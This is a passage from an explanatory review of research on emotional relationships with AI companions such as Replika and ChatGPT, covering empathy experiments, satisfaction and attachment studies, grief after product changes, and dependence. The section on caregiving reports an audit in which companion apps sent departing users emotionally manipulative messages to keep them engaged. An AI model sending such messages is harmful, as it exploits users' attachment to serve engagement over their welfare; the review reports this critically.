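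The advantage was harder to find in real exchanges. In the third experiment, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own and got one message back from either a person or GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. As before, those who wrote to the AI feared judgment less (an average of 1.39 against 1.74), but the two groups did not differ in anxiety, stress or negative mood. Raveendhran and Foulk emphasise an indirect effect, in which the AI reduced fear of judgment and people with less fear felt better. If that effect is real, something else about the exchange must have offset it. Alternatively, people who felt better for other reasons may have worried less about being judged.

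Their later experiments concern expectations. Before talking to anyone, 499 participants rated how much empathy they expected, averaging 6.18 out of 7 for people and 2.77 for AI. They then all talked to the same chatbot, but half believed it was a trained hotline worker. On a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected", the chatbot scored 71.9 among participants who knew it was a chatbot and 65.5 among those who thought it was human. This doesn't contradict Rubin's results, because a chatbot can greatly exceed an expectation of 2.77 and still seem less empathetic than a person who slightly exceeds 6.18. In the last experiment, which used real people and a real chatbot, participants rated the two about equally effective.

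The results on distress are harder to reconcile. Rubin and colleagues found fewer negative emotions under the human label, while Raveendhran and Foulk found more in their first two experiments. A human label may make care seem more genuine but judgment more threatening, with the situation determining which matters more. A scolding at work is embarrassing, so participants may have wanted above all to avoid looking foolish again. Someone grieving for a parent has less reason to fear the listener's opinion and may care more about whether the sympathy is real. The nurse is in between, since she is both sad and ashamed. None of these experiments directly compared embarrassing and sad situations, so this explanation is a guess.

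### Choosing a person anyway

People can rate a chatbot's replies higher than a human's, knowing the source, and still choose the human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) used truthful labels and found the modest preference for humans mentioned earlier, even though ChatGPT's replies were rated better. In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose who should respond to each. They chose a human 58% of the time, but about a quarter of them chose the AI for most of their situations.

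The AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. When undergraduate research assistants wrote them, participants rated the AI's replies about 0.8 points higher on a 7-point scale for empathy and for making them feel heard. When crisis responders and people selected for writing well wrote them, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. The AI's replies also did not consistently seem more authentic than this second group's or make participants feel more connected to the responder. Participants saw only replies from the source they had chosen, so some may have picked the AI for the situations that suited it best.

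Some of Rubin's participants would also have waited days or weeks for a human reply, according to *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, from BFHU, a charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review by several of these researchers, likewise reports that AI writes better text, but that people rate replies lower when they are labelled as AI and still prefer human empathy.

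In *Is Chatting With a Sophisticated Chatbot as Good as Chatting Online…?* (2022), Drouin and colleagues compared live conversations with Replika to conversations with human strangers, held either online or face to face. Replika used the most positive language of the three partners, but participants liked the people more. The experiment can't show that this was because participants knew Replika was a machine, since Replika at the time also wrote less coherently than a person.

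### Why costly care may mean more

One explanation for these preferences, set out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, is that people value care partly for what it reveals about the person who gives it. A friend who listens through a difficult evening gives time, attention and emotional energy that could have gone elsewhere, while a chatbot gives up nothing by replying. The psychologist Molly Crockett distinguishes "thick" empathy between people from the "thin" empathy a machine offers.

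The psychologist Anat Perry argues in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) that empathy changes what the recipient expects from the relationship, including how close the other person feels and how committed they will be in future. In her view, empathy loses this function when it takes little effort or becomes automatic.

Help that takes effort and is freely chosen is better evidence of friendship, because an acquaintance is less likely to give it. Suppose a man thinks a new colleague is equally likely to be a friend or an acquaintance. A friend would drive him to hospital at night eight times out of ten, and an acquaintance once in ten. If the colleague drives him, the probability that the colleague is a friend rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. A cheerful text message that either would send leaves the probability at 50%. A chatbot's sympathy is like the text message. The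 chatbot would answer anyone who typed the same words in much the same way, so its warmth isn't evidence that it cares about this particular user.

When a friend makes a sacrifice to help, it can increase perceived support because it is evidence that the friend will help again, including in ways a chatbot can't. A user can also be confident that a chatbot will answer tomorrow, but that confidence comes from how the service works, not from the chatbot's earlier kind replies.

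Some evidence fits the argument. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) describes experiments in which how much effort people believed a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they perceived. Wenger and colleagues asked participants how much effort had gone into each reply. In their second study, for each extra point of perceived effort, participants felt 1.09 points more heard by a human and 0.72 points more heard by an AI. The argument implies a larger increase for humans, but the difference was not statistically clear in their fourth study.

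But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have judged effort by the length or polish of the text, or answered as if the AI were a person. Either way, they did not automatically dismiss the AI's replies as effortless. The same participants also rated effort and feeling heard at the same time, so a reply that made someone feel heard may then have seemed to have taken more effort.

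Another difficulty with the argument is that selective care leaves some people out. People sympathise more readily with those they love than with strangers, and they get tired. Someone whom others rarely choose to help gains little from the fact that their help would have meant more. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues point out in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI can simulate empathy without the same biases, and propose that its expressions of empathy could improve people's welfare. They also start from how these expressions make people feel. Whether a reply comforts somebody is an empirical question that the machine's lack of feeling doesn't settle.

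The evidence favours a middle position. A single chatbot reply can comfort people who know a machine wrote it, and Yin's participants felt equally heard by an AI and a stranger when the replies were accurately labelled. But the argument that care matters because it demands something of the giver is about how repeated acts of care affect a relationship, and a rating taken minutes after one message hardly tests it. A chatbot's lack of investment in the user may also explain why the label can both help and hurt, since the chatbot can't offer the reassurance of having been chosen but also can't threaten the user with rejection.

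### People who have always known

Participants in these experiments learned what their partner supposedly was and reacted within an hour, whereas committed Replika users have known for months or years that their partner is a machine. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. They also interviewed 30 heavy users.

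Many users were deeply attached to the chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience, a combination Manoli and colleagues call bounded personhood. They valued its emotional resonance and personal replies, which made it seem human, but also its constant availability and endless tolerance, which no human could match. For these users, knowing that the chatbot is a machine is therefore a drawback but also part of the attraction, since it can hear the same worry endlessly without seeming odd, or perhaps insincere, as a friend would.

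The attachment shows that people can care about a chatbot without mistaking it for a person, but knowing it is a machine may still weaken the support. Manoli and colleagues describe users as struggling with the contradiction, and anyone who found it unbearable had probably stopped using the chatbot before the survey. The label penalty in Yin's experiment was also smaller among people with a positive view of AI, and the Replika users were more positive about AI than the ChatGPT users. Committed users may feel less of a penalty because they already viewed AI positively, because of their experience with the chatbot, or both.

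Repeated use could weaken or strengthen the effect. People might notice the chatbot's lack of feelings less over time, but Raveendhran and Foulk predict that their low expectations of AI will rise with experience, which would make it harder for a chatbot to surprise them with its empathy. The usual experiment can't easily settle this, because researchers would struggle to convince a longtime Replika user that a person had been writing the messages.

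The fact that the partner is a machine also matters because of how other people react. Replika users often hesitate to tell anyone about the relationship because they have met with disapproval or expect it. Someone who is comfortable with loving a chatbot may still have nobody to talk to when the relationship is going badly.

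## Are users as satisfied with and as close to a chatbot as to people?

People who have had a chatbot companion for months can judge the relationship as a whole, which participants in a one-hour experiment can't. Three studies compare such judgments with judgments of human relationships. Two of them compare chatbot users with a separate group of people in human relationships. In the third, Replika users rate both the app and the people in their own lives.

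### Chatbots and human partners

In *The Imitation of Intimacy*, Masterson, Ye and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 US adults through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Fifty had an intimate relationship with a chatbot, 50 had a long-distance human partner and 50 had a human partner nearby. The chatbot group included users of ChatGPT and other general assistants, as long as they confirmed that the relationship was intimate. Everyone answered the same questions, with "chatbot" in place of "partner" where necessary. Long-distance couples also conduct much of their relationship through a screen, so including them helps to separate the effect of a partner not being human from the effect of a partner being far away.

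Eight of the questions measured intimacy on a 7-point scale. Based on Reis and Shaver's model, they covered how empathetically the partner responded and how much each side disclosed. Intimacy averaged 5.70 in the chatbot group, 6.16 in the long-distance group and 6.18 in the in-person group. The chatbot group scored significantly lower than both human groups, which did not differ detectably from each other. Distance seemed to make little difference to couples' intimacy, so the chatbot's lack of a body probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

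The gap is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average), which is medium-sized by the usual standards. All three averages are high, however, and chatbot users described their relationships in much the same terms as everyone else. One said the chatbot made them feel "listened to and understood", and someone with a partner nearby said their partner made them "feel seen".

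People who reported more intimacy were also more satisfied. Among people of the same age and loneliness, those one standard deviation higher in intimacy tended to be 0.56 standard deviations higher in satisfaction (β = 0.56). Masterson and colleagues found no sign that this link was weaker for chatbots than for human partners. The intimacy model therefore seems to describe what makes a chatbot relationship satisfying, as well as what makes people feel close after a single chat.

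They also found no detectable difference in satisfaction between the three groups, and concluded that relationships with chatbots can be as satisfying as human partnerships. But their analysis adjusted for intimacy, as well as age and loneliness, so it compared chatbot users with people who felt equally intimate with a human partner. Chatbot users felt less intimate on average, and if that made them less satisfied, the adjustment could have hidden the difference.

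If chatbot users are half a standard deviation lower in intimacy, and each standard deviation of intimacy is associated with 0.56 standard deviations of satisfaction, they should be roughly 0.3 standard deviations less satisfied. Masterson and colleagues do not give the average satisfaction of each group, so readers can't check this estimate. Something else about chatbots, such as their constant availability, could also offset the effect of lower intimacy on satisfaction.

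The human partners were a demanding benchmark, but not the most demanding one. The researchers tried to match the groups by recruiting people whose human relationships had lasted between 7 and 18 months. These relationships averaged about two years, so some were clearly older, but most participants were probably not comparing a chatbot's support with that of a spouse of twenty years. The chatbot relationships averaged 16 months. Chatbot users were also older, with an average age of 39 compared with 32 in the in-person group, so the analysis adjusted for age.

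### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A study can fail to find a significant difference because none exists or because the study is too small to detect it.

Suppose people with human partners are somewhat more satisfied than people with chatbot companions, and researchers compare 50 people from each group. The averages of two samples this size would differ by chance even if the two populations were identical. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is √(2/50), or 0.2 standard deviations. To count as significant, the observed difference must be about 1.96 times as large, or 0.39 standard deviations.

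A true difference of exactly 0.39 standard deviations would be statistically significant only about half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below the threshold as often as above it. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That requires a true difference 0.84 standard errors larger, or (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 = 0.56 standard deviations. With 155 people per group, the standard error falls to 0.114 and the detectable difference to about 0.32 standard deviations.

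| People per group | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | about 32% | ±0.39 |
| 155 | 0.32 | about 75% | ±0.22 |
| 400 | 0.20 | about 99% | ±0.14 |

*All differences are in standard deviations.*

The estimated difference in satisfaction of 0.3 is well below what a study with groups of 50 can reliably detect. If the difference were real, a study of that size would miss it about two times out of three. The difference would also be big enough to matter. A randomly chosen person with a human partner would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen chatbot user about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups were equally satisfied.

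To show that two groups are equal, researchers must decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole margin of error falls within it. If they chose 0.3 standard deviations, two groups of 50 could not meet this standard even if their averages were identical, because a true difference of up to 0.39 in either direction would remain plausible. These figures apply only approximately to Masterson and colleagues' study, which used a more complicated regression. Their result still leaves open whether chatbots are as satisfying as people, somewhat less satisfying or somewhat more satisfying.

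### Similar intimacy in a larger study

Masterson, Ye and Robert returned to the question in November 2026 with 463 people, or about 155 per group if divided three ways. This time, chatbot users reported levels of emotional intimacy (closeness from sharing feelings) and intellectual intimacy (closeness from sharing ideas) similar to those in human relationships.

The larger study may not have found the earlier gap because it used different measures. Both kinds of intimacy it measured can develop through words alone, which suits a chatbot. The earlier scale also covered how much the partner discloses, which puts a chatbot at a disadvantage because it has no life to talk about. A user might feel that a chatbot understands her grief and enjoy discussing novels with it, but still give it a low score for sharing its own troubles. If this explanation is right, the larger study found similar closeness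 in the areas where chatbots are strongest.

Chance may also have played a part. With 50 people per group, the earlier gap of half a standard deviation has a margin of error of about 0.4, so the true gap could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 standard deviations. Groups of 155 would usually be too small to detect a gap near the bottom of that range, but they would almost certainly have revealed a gap of half a standard deviation on the same scale. The two samples may also have contained different kinds of users. Researchers could test whether the chatbot falls behind only on the questions about its own disclosures by giving both sets of questions to the same people.

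### Satisfied with the chatbot but lonely

Among the chatbot users in the larger study, those with greater emotional intimacy were more satisfied with the relationship. They were also lonelier, but the link between intimacy and loneliness disappeared once Masterson, Ye and Robert accounted for social support.

A person can be satisfied with a chatbot and still be lonely, because satisfaction concerns one relationship and loneliness concerns their whole social life. A widower might look forward to talking to his chatbot every evening and rate it highly, but still have nobody to eat with on Sundays. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction by treating loneliness separately from relatedness, the need to feel connected, cared for and socially significant. Researchers who measured only satisfaction could count the widower as a success and miss his loneliness.

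Adjusting for social support means comparing people who have similar amounts of it. The invented figures below show how this can make a link disappear. They describe 200 chatbot users, half of whom have little support from other people.

| Support from other people | Users close to their chatbot | Users not close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 70 users, of whom 42 are lonely (60%) | 30 users, of whom 18 are lonely (60%) |
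| Plenty | 30 users, of whom 6 are lonely (20%) | 70 users, of whom 14 are lonely (20%) |
| Both groups together | 100 users, of whom 48 are lonely (48%) | 100 users, of whom 32 are lonely (32%) |

Among users who feel close to their chatbot, 48% are lonely, compared with 32% of those who don't. This gap exists only because people with little support are more likely both to be lonely and to feel close to their chatbot. Among people with the same amount of support, loneliness is equally common whether or not they feel close to their chatbot.

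In the most reassuring interpretation, people with few others to rely on were already lonely before they grew close to a chatbot, and it did not make them lonelier. But the same figures could arise if some users spent so much time with a chatbot that they saw less of their friends, lost their support and became lonely. Adjusting for support would then hide the harm, because the chatbot would have made these users lonely by reducing their support.

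In the smaller study, however, lonelier people were slightly less satisfied with their relationship across all three groups (β = −0.16), after adjusting for age and intimacy. Both results can be true, because lonely people may grow closer to a chatbot, which raises their satisfaction, but still be a little less satisfied than others who feel equally close to theirs.

### Replika compared with friends and family

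In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) posted a survey in four Reddit communities for Replika users and got usable answers from 101 volunteers, who were 31 years old on average and mostly men. Each participant rated eight relationships in random order: a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand, an app and their Replika. For each, they answered one question about support, one about satisfaction and one about closeness. The support question asked how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 100, that they could count on the person or product when things went wrong.

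On all three measures, Replika's average rating was higher than a close friend's but lower than a close family member's. Replika was also rated above strangers, acquaintances, colleagues, the other app and the brand. This is the most favourable result for chatbots in any of the three comparisons. The support result is especially favourable because the question concerns perceived support, which seems to matter more than received support.

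The paper's abstract says users felt closer to Replika than to "even their best human friend". This goes slightly further than the ratings, because the survey asked about "your close friend", and a participant with several could have had any of them in mind. The list also had no separate entry for a romantic partner, although roughly half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with the app, according to an earlier business case study that the paper cites. Someone who thinks of Replika as a girlfriend would have been comparing a romance with a friendship. Some participants may have counted a spouse as family, but the survey can't show how Replika compares with human partners in general.

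Having the same person rate both Replika and a friend has one clear advantage over comparing separate groups. Some people give high ratings to everything and others rarely go above the middle of a scale, and this habit largely cancels out when it affects both ratings. Differences in age, personality and general loneliness between chatbot users and other people also matter less. But if a participant has only distant friendships, Replika could score higher because the friendship it is compared with is weak.

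These results don't extend to every chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a similar study in which ChatGPT users consistently placed the assistant below all their human relationships. ChatGPT can also write warm replies, so the difference probably depends largely on how people use each product. Most ChatGPT users are not looking for a friend, whereas people who join a Replika forum have usually found something they value in the relationship. Masterson and colleagues also included some ChatGPT users in their surveys of human partners and chatbots, but chose them because they had an intimate relationship with it.

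The Replika ratings are consistent with the smaller partner study, because in both the chatbot ranks below at least one of the closest human relationships. Enthusiastic users rated Replika above a close friend but below a close relative, and people with chatbot companions reported less intimacy than people with human partners.

### Who takes part

All these studies include mainly people who chose a chatbot relationship and kept it, which Masterson and colleagues acknowledge may have affected satisfaction. Unhappy couples break up too, but leaving a partner is usually harder than leaving a chatbot, and a shared home or children may keep a couple together for years. Samples of current relationships are therefore likely to contain more dissatisfied partners than dissatisfied chatbot users. This bias should favour the chatbot, so it strengthens the smaller study's finding of lower intimacy with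 chatbots and weakens the finding of no difference in satisfaction.

Requiring every relationship to be intimate also limits the partner surveys. It makes the groups more alike, which is reasonable for studying how intimacy and satisfaction are related. But it excludes the many people who use chatbots socially without feeling a bond, so the results can't show how satisfying an average user would find a chatbot. It may also hide differences at the top of the scale, because someone with an extraordinary marriage and someone with a very good chatbot could both choose 7 out of 7.

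The Reddit sample is even more selective. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that people in these communities may be especially loyal users, and say they wanted to study an unusual group, not consumers in general. People who volunteer for an unpaid survey about Replika probably care about it more than most users do. The survey's wording may also have encouraged favourable answers, since it asked about "your close friend (other than Replika)", which implies that Replika could be a close friend.

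People can have relationships with a chatbot and a human partner at the same time. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* reports that 15% of young adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Someone who lives with a partner may be satisfied with a chatbot that only offers conversation, because the partner meets other needs. Someone who relies on the chatbot for everything might judge it more harshly, or value it more because they have no alternative. Researchers should therefore report whether chatbot users also have human partners, and whether people with human partners also use chatbots.

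### What a single question can measure

Each of the three Replika ratings came from a single question, which kept a survey about eight relationships short but made each rating depend heavily on how people read the question. "I can count on my Replika when things go wrong" could mean that it will answer at three in the morning, which would justify a high score, or that it will be of practical use if the user loses their job, which would justify a low one.

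When a survey asks several questions, such misunderstandings partly cancel out, and researchers can check whether the answers are consistent with each other. Masterson and colleagues checked their seven questions about satisfaction and dropped the one about love because it did not fit well with the others. That made the scale more consistent, but their comparison of satisfaction therefore doesn't cover love, which many people would consider central to a good partnership.

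*Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people in relationships with AI companions, adapts statements from the Couples Satisfaction Index, including "I have a warm and comfortable relationship with" the companion. Comfort may mean something different with a chatbot than with a partner. Couples who feel comfortable together have usually had to get through disagreements, while a chatbot that rarely objects can be comfortable from the first day. Both relationships could get the highest score, and more questions about comfort would not reveal the difference.

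### Do people judge an app and a partner by the same standard?

Expectations affect satisfaction. A user might give a chatbot 6 out of 7 because it remembered her hospital appointment, and her husband 5 because he remembered it too but didn't take the day off to go with her. He did no less than the chatbot, but she expected more of him. If many people rate this way, equal satisfaction scores don't mean that chatbots and people provide equal support.

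There is some evidence that people hold chatbots to a different standard. In Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments, participants expected far less empathy from AI than from people, and a chatbot easily exceeded those expectations. Among the chatbot users Masterson and colleagues surveyed, 27 out of 50 were interested in extending the relationship into the physical world, and some wanted the chatbot to have a body. These users could be satisfied with the chatbot as software and still notice that it lacked things they wanted in a partner.

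In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults who had dated AI companions, one young man described the relationship as "instant, immediate, and very easy" compared with the effort that real people require. He also called it "mostly one-sided", which would normally be a serious complaint about a human relationship, but he still enjoyed how little it demanded. A single satisfaction score would combine these two judgments without showing how he weighed them.

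The standard also varies between products. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports scores for how strongly users saw their chatbot in different roles. ChatGPT users gave it 14.21 as an assistant and 7.21 as a friend. Replika users gave theirs 13.02 as a friend, 10.03 as an assistant and 8.31 as a family member. Replika users may therefore judge it roughly as they would judge a friend, which would make its high rating in the Reddit survey more meaningful. But seeing Replika as a friend doesn't show that they expect everything from it that they would from a human friend.

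Direct comparisons make it harder for people to judge chatbots and friends by different standards. De Freitas and colleagues asked the same person to rate a friend and a chatbot one after the other, which encourages consistency but doesn't guarantee it. Asking which of the two is better, or which the person would choose, encourages it more. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* describes a survey of almost 3,000 people in which 43% of those who chatted with AI as a romantic partner thought it listened better than real people, and 31% felt that it understood them better. Only 21% said that they preferred communicating with it. Many users evidently think a chatbot listens better but don't prefer it overall, perhaps because they want more from another person than to be heard.

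Teenagers' comparisons support the same conclusion. In a Common Sense Media survey that De Freitas cites, 31% rated conversations with AI as at least as satisfying as those with human friends. That is a large minority, but a satisfying conversation is easier to have than a satisfying friendship.

Using a chatbot could also change how people judge each other. In a study summarised on the website Sex and Psychology, people with Replika partners said that human relationships were "full of uncertainty and the potential for harm", while with a chatbot they never had to feel rejected or lied to. Users who come to expect this from people, though no human partner can promise it, may rate the people in their lives lower even when those people treat them no worse than before. The chatbot would then look better by comparison.

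## Do users become attached to chatbots as they do to people?

Attachment theory is about relationships like the one a woman has with the sister she phones when she gets bad news, rather than those with colleagues she merely likes. The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed the theory to explain why young children cling to their parents. He proposed that danger, illness, tiredness or a parent's absence activates an inborn system that makes the child seek the parent, and that the system settles once the child feels safe. Later researchers extended the theory to adults, whose main attachment figure is often a romantic partner.

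Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: staying close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance), turning to it for comfort (safe haven), feeling distress when it is absent (separation distress) and drawing enough confidence from it to explore and cope alone (secure base).

### Closeness, comfort and confidence

Xie and Pentina (2022), in *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, looked for these marks in interviews with 14 Replika users during the pandemic. Twelve came from a Replika forum on Reddit, and the other two appear to be the researchers, who tried the app and recorded their own experience. Nine of the 14 felt some attachment, including four who described themselves as deeply attached or even addicted. One man had spent enough time with two Replika characters to reach high levels in the app, but felt nothing for either because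 they were "merely programs".

Most of the users talked to Replika every day, and some kept it open while they worked or always chatted before going to sleep. This looks like proximity maintenance, but it is weak evidence of attachment because keeping an app close takes almost no effort. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* also points out that one person may use a chatbot for casual fun while another, who uses it just as often, relies on it to control their emotions.

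The evidence that chatbots serve as a safe haven is better. Xie and Pentina's interviewees turned to Replika when they felt anxious or lonely, and several had downloaded it after a breakup or during an illness. In the Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, which De Freitas cites, 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support, and a third had chosen one over a real person for an important or serious conversation. The second result is stronger evidence of attachment, because an attachment figure is someone a person prefers to others for important matters.

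De Freitas considers the evidence that chatbots serve as a secure base the most tentative. Some of Xie and Pentina's interviewees said Replika encouraged them to try new things or to be more open with friends. In a six-week study that De Freitas describes, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. But an app could have the same effect by suggesting that students join a club, even if they felt no attachment to the app.

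### Why chatbots might attract unusually strong attachment

De Freitas argues that relationships with AI companions already show all four marks, and calls the companions "hyper attachment" objects, meaning they provoke especially strong attachment. De Freitas compares them with objects, celebrities, pets and people. Celebrities don't reply, pets can't validate what someone says, and people are often busy or critical. An AI companion replies, seems empathetic, validates the user, doesn't judge and is always available. It can also seem to have an inner life and to need care.

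This explains why people might become attached to a chatbot, but the choice of features favours the chatbot. People would come out ahead if the list included touch, a shared past or protection from danger. Appearing to have an inner life may also matter less than De Freitas suggests, since many users in Manoli and colleagues' study were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it was sentient.

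The argument also covers people's urge to look after others. Xie and Pentina's interviewees cheered Replika up when it seemed sad, though they knew it was a program. Companies can exploit this urge. De Freitas describes an audit in which all five companion platforms responded to people trying to leave with emotionally manipulative messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept people talking longer. A user who feels both comforted and needed has two reasons to stay. De Freitas therefore predicts that such messages will work best on people who are already attached, though this still needs testing.

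### Losing a companion

Separation distress is easier to study than the other marks, because companies sometimes change or withdraw their chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues, whose earlier survey found that Replika users felt closer to the app than to a close friend, asked 120 Replika users to imagine that it no longer existed, and to imagine losing a pet and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. To separate grief from annoyance, they first asked how disappointed and frustrated participants would be, then whether participants would mourn and whether life would have less meaning.

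Expected mourning for Replika averaged 64 out of 100, lower than for a pet (75) but higher than for everything else on the list, including a favourite brand (47). Participants expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app or car as to lose Replika, so only mourning clearly distinguished Replika from these. The list included no people, so the results can't show how losing Replika would compare with losing a friend. Participants may also have predicted their feelings badly.

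Replika users had already experienced a real loss. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role play, a paid feature, for users everywhere without warning. Characters that used to flirt back now responded with "let's change the subject". Because the timing was unrelated to how users were feeling, De Freitas and colleagues treated the change as a natural experiment and used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023.

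| Posts in Replika communities | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose from about 25% of the total to about 38%. Their share did not rise over the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal almost certainly caused the increase. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. They judged that 65 really expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika and 40 to losing their Replika altogether.

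Grief was only part of the reaction. Posts about refunds increased far more than posts with mental health terms, and customers who lose something they paid for may be angry whether or not they are attached to it. The number of posts also quadrupled, probably because upset users who rarely posted now had a reason to. The mood of the forum may therefore have worsened more than that of the average user.

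A later comparison makes it more likely that attachment is part of the explanation. De Freitas reports that users also complained when OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they expressed less sadness and fewer wrote about a total loss. After both updates, signs of poor mental health and pleas for the old version were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) likewise describe users who report grief comparable to human loss after updates, safety interventions or shutdowns. They add that no platform has designed an ending to help users through that grief.

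### The same app with a different character

De Freitas and colleagues propose that users mourned because Replika's character no longer seemed to be the same one, even though the app remained available throughout February 2023. Families can feel something similar when dementia changes a relative's personality.

To test this, they asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion the same or made it turn cold and reject their attempts to spend time together. Some participants also read that they could restore the original. Mourning averaged 51 out of 100 after the cold update, but 39 if users could undo it. When the companion stayed the same, mourning averaged 8, or 16 with the option to restore, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change. Participants who felt they had lost the original companion tended to mourn more, as the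 explanation predicts.

Another experiment, with 302 users, tested whether improvements to a companion could also cause mourning. Some participants imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language, while others imagined that it could now talk to over 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them.

| Imagined update | Sense that the original was lost (out of 100) | Mourning (out of 100) |
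|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better understanding of language | 46 | 21 |
| Talks to and loves many other users | 57 | 40 |

An update that improved the companion's language skills made it seem much less like the original but caused little mourning. An update that made it love hundreds of other users changed its perceived identity only slightly more, yet caused almost twice as much mourning. Loss of identity therefore can't fully explain the mourning. Users may also have minded no longer being special to the companion, which is closer to jealousy than to bereavement. Both experiments used imagined updates, so they are better evidence of which changes matter than of how much grief a real change would cause.

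### Attachment styles and age

Attachment style describes how a person approaches close relationships. Secure people are comfortable relying on others, while anxious people fear abandonment and seek reassurance. Avoidant people keep their distance, and ambivalent people both want closeness and fear it. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 active users of AI companions, mostly from Replika communities, and measured their loneliness, intimacy with the companion and attachment style in romantic relationships.

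Lonelier users reported slightly more intimacy with their companion overall, but the link depended on attachment style. The table gives the difference in intimacy for each extra point of loneliness, both on 7-point scales.

| Attachment style | Share of users | Difference in intimacy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 55% | −0.17 | No |
| Avoidant | 10% | +0.37 | Yes |
| Anxious | 18% | +0.10 | No |
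| Ambivalent | 17% | +0.26 | Yes |

The result for avoidant users is surprising because they normally hold back from intimacy with people. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that a chatbot makes closeness less risky, since users can control it and need not fear its judgment. Secure users may prefer to turn to other people when they are lonely. Ciriello and colleagues also state that lonelier secure users felt less intimacy with their companion, but that estimate is also compatible with no link. The difference between secure users and the avoidant and ambivalent groups is better supported by the evidence.

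Even so, the avoidant group contained only about 28 people. It is also unclear how the researchers assigned styles. They describe splitting the sample at the median, which should put about half of it in the two high-avoidance groups, but only 27% ended up there. Because the survey took place at a single time, growing close to a chatbot could have affected users' loneliness, or their loneliness could have affected how close they grew to it.

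Older users reported more intimacy with their companion chatbot, even when they were not especially lonely. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that as people age, they increasingly value meaningful relationships that demand little. The study treated age as a separate influence, so its results don't show whether the link between loneliness and intimacy varies with age.

The survey asked about attachment to romantic partners, so it can't show whether users are securely or anxiously attached to the chatbot. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* suggests that someone anxiously attached to an AI would need emotional reassurance from it and fear an inadequate response, while someone avoidant would be uncomfortable getting close to it.

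### How comfort could become dependence

Relying on an attachment figure is normal, and according to attachment theory it helps people manage on their own. Reliance becomes a problem when a person can no longer handle distress without the figure or control how much time they spend with it.

Constant validation could gradually lead to this. Suppose the nurse from the earlier example feels better after her chatbot tells her that her shame makes sense. The relief makes her more likely to turn to it after the next bad shift, and later after a colleague's awkward remark. A friend would comfort her too, but might be asleep or might suggest that she talk to the colleague. She would then have to wait, calm herself down or sort out the disagreement. If the chatbot always answers first, she gets less practice at these things, and the next upset may feel harder to bear without it. She could become dependent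 in this way even if every reply were kind and reasonable.

The products' design may strengthen this pattern. *AI in Psychotherapy* explains that constant availability makes a chatbot feel reliable and personalised answers make the user feel known. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that these relationships have no natural endpoint, and that a companion can itself behave as if it were anxiously attached.

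Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, looked for signs of dependence in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. A language model extracted 8,207 interactions between users and AI companions and assigned the companion in each to one of ten roles, such as friend, soulmate or coach. It then looked for six signs of behavioural addiction:

- The companion dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
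- The person uses it to regulate their mood.
- Use escalates over time.
- The person feels anxious without it.
- It disrupts relationships, work or personal goals.
- Attempts to stop fail.

Using the companion to regulate mood was the most common sign in every role. The companion dominated users' thoughts in 32% of interactions with soulmates and 29% of those with romantic partners. Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%). A practical role therefore doesn't seem to protect users from harm. But people who want a coach may already have trouble at work or at home, and it's unclear from the posts which came first.

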